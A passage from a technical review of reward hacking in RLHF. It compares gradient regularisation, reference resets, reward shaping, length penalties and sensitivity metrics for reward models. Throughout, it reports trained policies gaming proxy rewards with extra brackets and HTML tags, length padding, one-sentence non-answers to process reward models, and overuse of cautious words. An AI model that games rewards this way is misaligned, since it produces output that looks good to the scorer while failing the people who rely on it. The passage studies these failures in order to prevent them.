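where φ stands for the policy's parameters, J for its average score and γ for the strength of the penalty. At the top of any smooth peak the gradient is zero, whether the peak is narrow or wide. But training takes noisy steps and rarely sits exactly at the top. Take a single parameter and a peak with J = −aφ²/2, whose gradient has size a|φ|. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, the squared gradient is 1 for a narrow peak with a = 10 and 0.01 for a wide one with a = 1. The penalty therefore steers training towards wide peaks.

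The argument that this keeps the reward model accurate has two more steps. The first is that a wide peak in parameter space means the score changes slowly around the policy's typical response. To prove this, Ackermann and colleagues assume that responses are points in a continuous space, that the policy draws them from a normal distribution of fixed shape, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes only gradually.

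The second step concerns two responses at most δ apart. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward has a Lipschitz constant L, so the two true rewards differ by at most Lδ. If the proxy rewards differ by more than some larger number K, the proxy must be wrong about this pair. Let P be the probability that two responses from the policy form such a pair. The proxy's Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

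2 · [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² · P

Suppose K is 2.0 and Lδ is 0.2. The true preference probability is at most 0.55, while the proxy's is above 0.88. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the extra loss is at least 2 × 0.33² × 0.1, or about 0.02.

Under the bound, steep score differences between similar responses prove that the proxy is wrong, but a proxy without them can still be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could steer a policy towards a flat region where the proxy is wrong, which would make the size of the gradient misleading. They also note that the true reward in maths may not be Lipschitz, since changing a single digit can make a right answer wrong.

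Applying the penalty requires computing the gradient, shifting the parameters a small step along it, and computing the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the gradient changes. In one experiment, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

The next table shows win rates on AlpacaFarm and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for AlpacaFarm and judged the results. On GSM8K, the reward came either from an LLM judge that saw the correct answer or from a program that checked the answer. Both GSM8K rewards also included credit for correct formatting.

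| Task and reward | Policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | Qwen2.5 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, LLM judge | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, LLM judge | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
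| GSM8K, program | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, program | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The runs with the LLM judge come closest to what the hypothesis predicts. Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to add unnecessary brackets and new HTML tags, which raised the judge's score while accuracy fell. Such additions should not affect a verdict on a maths answer, so the policy was exploiting the kind of weakness that researchers test for in rewording experiments. The gradient also grew as the hacking began.

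The runs in which a program checks the answers serve as a rough control, because the program can't mark a wrong answer as right. Gradient regularisation still raised accuracy in these runs by 3 to 4 points over no penalty, so some of its benefit is unrelated to the judge's unreliability. With the judge, it raised accuracy by much more, 20 points for the smaller policy and 66 for the larger. However, a KL penalty, which does not directly select for flatness, achieved most of the improvement for the larger policy.

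### Resetting the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues also tested an indirect way of reaching flat regions. Every 200 steps, they replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. It also rose with two other models, but with Qwen2.5 1.5B it fell from 82.5% to 82.0%.

In theory, resetting the reference is equivalent to using a weaker penalty. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), apart from normalisation. After k rounds, each using the previous round's optimal policy as its reference, the factor is exp(kr/β), the same as for a single round with penalty β/k. Five rounds with β = 0.3 should therefore match one with β = 0.06. In the experiment, the two reached similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was considerably higher with resets. Training against the same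 reward model can therefore produce better or worse responses at about the same score, depending on how the training is done.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatness. Late in each round, the gradient shrank, the average score became less sensitive to changes in the policy's parameters, and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's responses. But when they penalised the gradient directly on the same task, with one run per setting, the best win rate was 58.4%. If flatness fully explained the improvement, the direct penalty should have come closer to 78.1%. Resets also keep the policy near responses that worked well in the previous round, which may help in itself.

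### A flat policy is not a smooth reward

The gradient of the score in the policy's parameters can be small even when the reward model is sensitive to its input. Suppose a response is a single number y = cφ, where φ is the policy's only parameter, and the reward has slope s in y. The slope of the score in φ is then c · s, so halving c halves this slope without changing the reward model. Conversely, a very smooth reward can have a steep slope in φ if a small change in φ changes the response a lot. A policy that always writes the same response, and keeps doing so when its parameters change slightly, has a gradient of zero under any reward model. Gradient regularisation limits the product c · s, while rewording experiments concern s.

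Training of image generators offers a closer test of the reward's own slope. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measured how much the score of a generated image falls when the image moves a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

r(x) − r(x − ρ · ∇r/‖∇r‖)

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained with one reward model, HPSv2, while two others, PickScore and ImageReward, served as stand-ins for human preference. During training, sharpness correlated with the PickScore score at −0.802 and with the ImageReward score at −0.669. Sharpness and the scores may simply have drifted as training went on, so the correlations alone don't show that one caused the other.

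Kim and Sim then replaced each image's reward with the approximate minimum over its neighbourhood. If an image scores 10 but almost identical images score 2, its new reward is about 2. This reduced reward hacking without retraining the reward model. A version that perturbed the generator's parameters instead did the same, and combining the two worked best.

The result may not carry over to text. The image generator learns from the gradient of the reward with respect to the image, so training follows the steepest direction even if random changes would rarely lie along it. The text-training methods described here use only the scores of responses the policy has written, so they can exploit a steep direction only if the policy happens to write a response that lies along it.

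### Bounded rewards

Reward shaping transforms the score before the optimiser uses it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend the sigmoid of the difference between a response's score and the score of a reference response from the starting model:

σ(r − r_ref)

The transformed reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that the response beats the reference. It rises fastest when the two scores are equal, as they are when training begins, and levels off as it approaches 1. Raising a response's score from 0 to 1 above the reference adds 0.23 to its reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 above adds only 0.011. A one-point scoring error therefore changes the reward about a twentieth as much in the higher range.

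The transformation changes only how much an error counts in training and leaves preferences just as fragile. It preserves the order of any two responses to the same prompt, so a perturbation that reverses their scores also reverses their rewards, and the smallest perturbation that flips a preference is the same size as before.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. Training on the raw score gave a length-corrected win rate of 0.1%, so hacking had ruined the policy. Training with the sigmoid gave 70.8%. Rescaling scores by the lowest and highest seen so far gave 67.0%, even though this transformation doesn't level off. Rescaling works more like a stronger KL penalty, since dividing all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the penalty's coefficient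 β by 10. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average gave 0.0%, perhaps because the limits could rise along with the scores.

The reward ceiling's effect on the optimal policy can't explain these results. Fu and colleagues used a KL penalty of only 0.005, so even a difference of 0.011 in shaped reward would multiply a response's odds by about 10 at the optimum. They suggest that very large rewards destabilize the predictions of PPO's critic, a second network trained to predict future reward. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic, as expected if this explanation is right. Shaping did little to raise the best win rate reached during training. It mainly prevented the later collapse, and Qwen3-4B, which did not collapse with raw scores, benefited less.

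A reward that levels off can also remove the signal that training needs. In *SHIFT* (2026), which trains video generators, applying a sigmoid to the raw score pushed most rewards close to 0 or 1, so the advantages within each group shrank to almost nothing and training stalled. Using the raw score and limiting the size of the advantages worked better. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) instead uses a target calibrated on real examples to set where the reward levels off. The reward's slope stays close to 1 below the target and is one half at the target, and the reward levels off above it.

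### What would isolate the cause

These methods all leave the reward model unchanged and alter how the optimiser responds to it. Their successes show that training can avoid some of the damage, but not that a less sensitive reward model would have prevented it. SignCert-PO, for example, also kept the policy closer to its starting point, which gives the policy less opportunity to exploit errors of any kind. Shuffling the weights among the responses in each batch would be a simple control. If the shuffled weights worked as well, the benefit would not depend on which scores were fragile.

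Making the reward model more accurate helped about as much as discounting its fragile scores. When Ono and colleagues periodically retrained the Pythia 1B reward model on the policy's latest responses, standard training reached 57.6%. SignCert-PO reached 60.0% without this retraining and 62.3% with it. With five times as much preference data and no retraining, standard training reached 63.3%. Combining retraining with SignCert-PO added little, so the two probably correct many of the same errors. Those errors may come from a lack of relevant training data, with fragility as a symptom. Retraining and extra data may also have made the scores less fragile, but Ono and colleagues don't report whether they did.

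Comparing different reward models makes it hard to isolate the effect of sensitivity, because the models also differ in other ways. Zang and colleagues found a correlation between a reward model's risk and the resulting policy, but their models differed in far more than sensitivity. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty directly changed a reward model's sensitivity, but it also changed its accuracy. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) pairs perturbation tests with training runs for process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, but its two models also differ in size and origin.

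A decisive experiment would train two reward models with the same accuracy on the policy's responses and the same spread of scores, but make one much less sensitive to rewording. It would then use the same optimiser to train policies against each model, with several random seeds. If fragility causes reward hacking, the gold reward should start to fall at a larger KL divergence under the less sensitive model. If the cause is instead that the reward models lack information about unfamiliar responses, the gold reward should start to fall at about the same KL divergence under both.

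## Reward models that ignore rewording and are hacked all the same

Suppose a reward model's score equals the true quality of a response plus 0.01 points for every token. Replacing a word changes the length by a token or two, which changes the score by at most about 0.02. A response that leads by 2.0 points keeps its lead until the other response grows by 200 tokens. This reward model would therefore appear very stable in any test that makes small edits. Yet 1,000 tokens of padding add 10 points, enough to outweigh almost any difference in quality.

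A condition number describes one small step, but training takes many steps and can take them all in the same direction. If a policy's responses to a prompt are equally good but vary in length by about 50 tokens, the longer ones score higher, so training makes them more likely. The next responses are longer on average and still vary in length, so training lengthens them again. After twenty rounds that each add 50 tokens, the responses are 1,000 tokens longer.

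The small slope gives even less protection under GRPO, which usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*). If two equally good responses have 300 and 310 tokens, their scores differ by 0.1, so each lies 0.05 from the mean and the standard deviation is also 0.05. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, the same as if the responses differed by 1,000 tokens.

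Real reward models have biases of this kind. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since longer responses can be better. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that its developers' reward models preferred longer outputs regardless of reasoning quality. Testing for and correcting this bias before training often failed to prevent it during training, so the developers monitored length throughout.

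Penalizing length by subtracting a fixed amount per token adds another smooth term that training can exploit. Li and colleagues point out that a policy can then raise its reward by writing very short responses, regardless of quality. They instead multiply the reward by 1/(1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄), where ℓ is the response's length, ℓ̄ the group's average length and α a constant. A worthless response with a reward of 0 then stays at 0 however short it is.

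A length penalty can also shift the problem to a different feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork V2 reward model and subtracted 0, 0.04 or 0.08 points per token from the reward, with four runs for each setting. The penalty shortened the responses, but the policy expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

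### Process reward models

The length example is artificial, but *Reward Under Attack* tested real process reward models, which score a solution step by step. The two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, so the study uses the last step's score as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to locate the first mistake, so the study uses its lowest step score. All scores lie between 0 and 1.

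The rewording test ran the two 7-billion-parameter models on thousands of altered solutions. GPT-4o made eight kinds of change and checked the results, and the researchers manually inspected cases where the score changed by more than 0.5. Four kinds should not change the score, and the researchers expected the other four to lower it. The table gives the average change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

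| Change | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Order changed within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Question replaced by another | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
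| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Rewording moved the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. Part of this stability may come from the 0-to-1 scale, because a drop from 0.99 to 0.95 is only 0.04 in score but 1.65 in log-odds.

Both models missed some of the corrupted solutions, but the study's main text and table are inconsistent about which ones. According to the text, the Skywork model's score typically fell by about 0.8 when the question was replaced with a different one, while the Qwen model's hardly moved. In the table, the Qwen model's score fell further on average. The Skywork model's score changes there have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. The text and table agree that the Skywork model reacted weakly to added assumptions,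 while the Qwen model penalised many of them heavily and ignored others.

Ignoring an added assumption isn't always a mistake. In the study's example, the assumption added to the solution is that two numbers are greater than 20, and the calculation then proceeds "accordingly". If the calculation doesn't use the assumption, the answer may still be right. Swapped questions and changed numbers are clearer tests, because the old solution rarely answers the new question.

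### Training on step scores

The study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. One run used the smaller Skywork model's scores as the only reward, and the other used the Qwen reward model's. The abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. In the detailed results, the Skywork reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the competition's 30 problems. The Qwen reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

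The policy trained with the Skywork model wrote elaborate but faulty solutions, while the one trained with the Qwen model wrote one introductory sentence and stopped. That sentence contained no mathematics and therefore no mathematical mistakes, so its lowest step score was high.

To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the study rephrased the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395), and the study attributes that share to style. It did not report rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions, which would show how much rephrasing lowers scores in general.

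The remaining 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, but the policy had not become noticeably better at mathematics. This part of the gain therefore came from something that a rewording test would not detect.

The Skywork results, however, are not a clean example of a stable reward model being hacked, because the rewording test used the 7-billion-parameter version and the training run used the smaller one, whose scores did change with rephrasing. Only the Qwen model went through both. It was the more stable of the two under most kinds of rewording, yet the policy trained against it collapsed completely. This one case shows that stability under rewording doesn't guarantee safety from hacking, but not how often stable models are hacked.

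The low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a policy with 1.5 billion parameters solves almost no AIME problems before training and might have learned little even from a perfect reward. A run that rewarded correct final answers would have shown how much improvement was possible. Even without that comparison, the rise in reward with no matching rise in accuracy is reward hacking.

### High scores over a wide region

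*Reward Under Attack* also searched for additions to flawed solutions that would raise their scores. For the smaller Skywork model, the search found an addition that raised the average score of eight solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. The same addition raised the average for eight solutions to unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The search had much less effect on the two larger models. On the unseen problems, the largest rises were from 0.32 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork model and from 0.29 to 0.31 for the Qwen model.

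The study then varied the additions it had found and recorded how the score changed. The smaller Skywork model's scores stayed high over a wide region around the successful addition, so they did not depend on one exact wording. The volume under the surface of scores was 1.49 around that addition and 0.69 around random text, a ratio of 2.2.

Perturbation tests would not flag a wide region of falsely high scores, because the score stays high when the text changes a little. Randomized smoothing, which averages over nearby inputs, would leave most of the false reward in place. SignCert-PO would help only if a small change to the reward model's final layer could reverse these scores. A wide region may be easier to exploit than a narrow one, since a policy's sampled responses are more likely to fall in it.

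But a surface twice as high over the same area has twice the volume, and the successful addition had raised the scores a great deal. The Qwen model had the largest volume, 1.57 compared with 0.42 for random text, even though the search had failed to raise its scores above their starting level. All of these figures come from eight problems, so they show that high scores for bad solutions can be stable, but not that this is typical.

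### Measuring wanted and unwanted sensitivity

Image classifiers showed the same problem earlier. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that networks react too strongly to irrelevant changes and too weakly to relevant ones. The researchers could alter what almost any image showed without changing the network's internal activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that training against small perturbations can make networks even less sensitive to relevant changes. Similarly, a reward model that has learned to ignore paraphrases could also have learned to ignore small but important corrections.

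A complete test therefore has to include changes that should matter. The label-flip test from Dev and colleagues does this for LLM judges, and Crome trains reward models on both changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models that score reasoning by removing the question, replacing it with another or changing its numbers, then measuring how far the score moves. Changing the numbers had the most effect, especially on grade-school problems, and removing the question had the least.

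They also used the altered inputs for best-of-n selection. The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of maths problems for two combinations of policy and reward model.

| Input to the reward model | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Llama-3.2 1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original question and solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Question removed | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Question replaced by another | 64.7% | 24.0% |
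| No selection (one response) | 64.4% | 24.8% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent and don't really understand the problem. The results also allow an explanation more favorable to the models. A solution usually restates the facts it uses, so a reward model can often judge it without the question. If the question is replaced with a different one, every candidate is wrong, and even a perfect reward model would have no basis for scoring the candidate that solves the original problem higher than the others. Selection would then do no better than picking a response at random, which matches the reported result.

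Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose two measures in *Discretizing Reward Models*. Discriminative ability is the share of unequal pairs in which the better response scores higher by more than a tolerance ε. Specificity is the share of equally good pairs whose scores differ by no more than ε. In one example, the task is to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner. An early Skywork model scored two correct answers, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah, at −1.3 and −19.3, and scored an incorrect answer, Jack Sock, at −18.8.

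On a set of prompts with several right answers, four well-known reward models had a discriminative ability of 93% to 99% but a specificity of only 35% to 45%. The tolerance was a tenth of the range of scores for each prompt. These specificity figures assume that all wrong answers to a prompt are equally bad, which may make them too low. They still show that a reward model can rank right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly and yet strongly prefer some answers over others of equal value.

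One can combine the two sides in a simple ratio:

selectivity = (average fall in score when a change makes the response worse) / (root-mean-square change in score when a change should not matter)

Selectivity divides the average drop in score after an error is inserted by the root mean square change under paraphrasing, which keeps rises and falls from cancelling out. Suppose reward model A's score drops by 1.5 on average when someone inserts a factual error and changes by 0.3 under paraphrasing, while reward model B's drops by 0.1 and changes by 0.05. Judged by paraphrasing alone, B would seem six times as stable. But A's selectivity is 5 and B's is 2, so errors are easier to tell apart from rewording in A's scores. Adding a constant to all scores or multiplying them by 10 changes neither ratio.

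Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses a similar ratio, inverted, for probes. A probe is a weighted sum of a language model's hidden state that measures some property of the text, so it has the same form as the final layer of a reward model. Some of Klein's probes measured whether a restaurant review praised the service. Rewriting only what the review said about the food should not have changed their scores, but with Qwen2.5-7B it moved them by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, even among probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best. In the training data, opinions of food and service had usually agreed. When Klein removed this correlation, most of the systematic effect disappeared.

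### Where a good ratio misleads

The averages and standard deviations from *Reward Under Attack* are enough to calculate selectivity. For the Qwen model, rephrasing has a root-mean-square effect of √(0.01² + 0.03²), or 0.032. Its selectivity is 10 for swapped questions, 25 for added assumptions and 27 for changed numbers. For the larger Skywork model, the figures are 3.7, 2.8 and 8.4. The Qwen model is clearly better by this measure, but its scores led the policy to stop solving problems altogether. None of the eight changes deleted the solution, so selectivity did not measure that failure.

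An average can also hide errors that a policy will learn to exploit. If the Qwen model's score either fell by 1 or stayed the same when GPT-4o added an assumption, an average fall of 0.78 means that 22% of the additions had no effect. Training favours whatever scores highest, so those 22% matter more than the rest. Reports of selectivity should therefore include how often a harmful change lowers the score by less than ordinary rewording does.

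The size of the irrelevant changes matters just as much. Suppose the reward is quality plus 0.01 per token, and a factual error lowers quality by 2 points. If rewording typically changes the length by 5 tokens, it changes the reward by 0.05, so selectivity is 2/0.05 = 40. For the same reward model, 1,000 tokens of padding changes the reward by 10, so selectivity is 2/10 = 0.2. The second figure predicts hacking, because a policy under training can write 1,000 extra tokens.

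*Thomson* (2026) uses a ratio with a different denominator to choose rewards for training. It divides the variance of a judge's expected scores across responses by the variance between repeated scores of the same response. This ratio was an imperfect but useful predictor of whether a reward would rise during training. But a length bias would also increase the ratio, because differences in length add to the variance across responses. The ratio therefore indicates whether a policy can learn from a reward, but doesn't measure whether what the policy learns is worthwhile.

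Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. Two reward models can agree on all of those responses and still differ on the ones a trained policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend testing corrections on the outputs of policies optimised against the corrected reward, while tracking several features such as length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with this evidence.

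### What rewording tests still catch

Rewording tests do find errors that training exploits. In *Reward Under Attack*, rephrasing hardly changed the scores of ordinary solutions but lowered those of the trained policy's solutions by 0.169 points. A sharp drop like this is a useful warning during training, and it can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

Viswanathan and colleagues give a more controlled example. They trained reward models on pairs of responses. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred response followed the instructions and the other did not. In the remaining 20%, both responses were equally correct and the preferred one used more cautious words, such as "possibly". Policies trained on the reward models' scores followed instructions better at first, but later they filled their responses with cautious words and correctness declined. A test that changed only the tone of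 a response would have revealed the reward models' preference for cautious words before the policies were trained, although a paraphrase that kept the tone might not have.

To fix this, they grouped responses whose scores were probably too close to distinguish and gave every response in a group the same reward. This reduced the overuse of cautious words. It also makes the reward less smooth, because a tiny change in score can move a response into another group. In the length example, if scores within 2 points of each other share a group, equally good responses that differ by less than 200 tokens all get the same reward. The policy then gets no extra reward for the first small step towards longer answers. So a reward with jumps can be harder to exploit than one with a small Lipschitz constant.

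With four existing reward models, grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and Viswanathan and colleagues found no significant losses. But each comparison had only three runs per method. In one comparison, average accuracy on maths problems fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run collapsed, but the runs varied too much for the drop to count as significant.

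The evidence from process reward models is also limited. *Reward Under Attack* tested three of them, none with more than 7 billion parameters, and trained one small policy. But other studies found similar failures, so the collapse under the Qwen model was not a fluke. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained on a process reward model began writing empty or very short responses after about 30 iterations. With another version of the reward model, the policy put its whole solution into a single long step.

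Some of these failures come from the way process reward models work and may not occur in models that score whole responses. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports policies that wrote irrelevant or empty replies. It explains that a process reward model scores each step without access to what follows, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if no solution comes after it. Before hacking set in at step 270, a 7-billion-parameter maths model's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to a peak of 49.3%. When the researchers supplied correct answers for a tenth of the problems, training remained stable and accuracy reached 53.3%.
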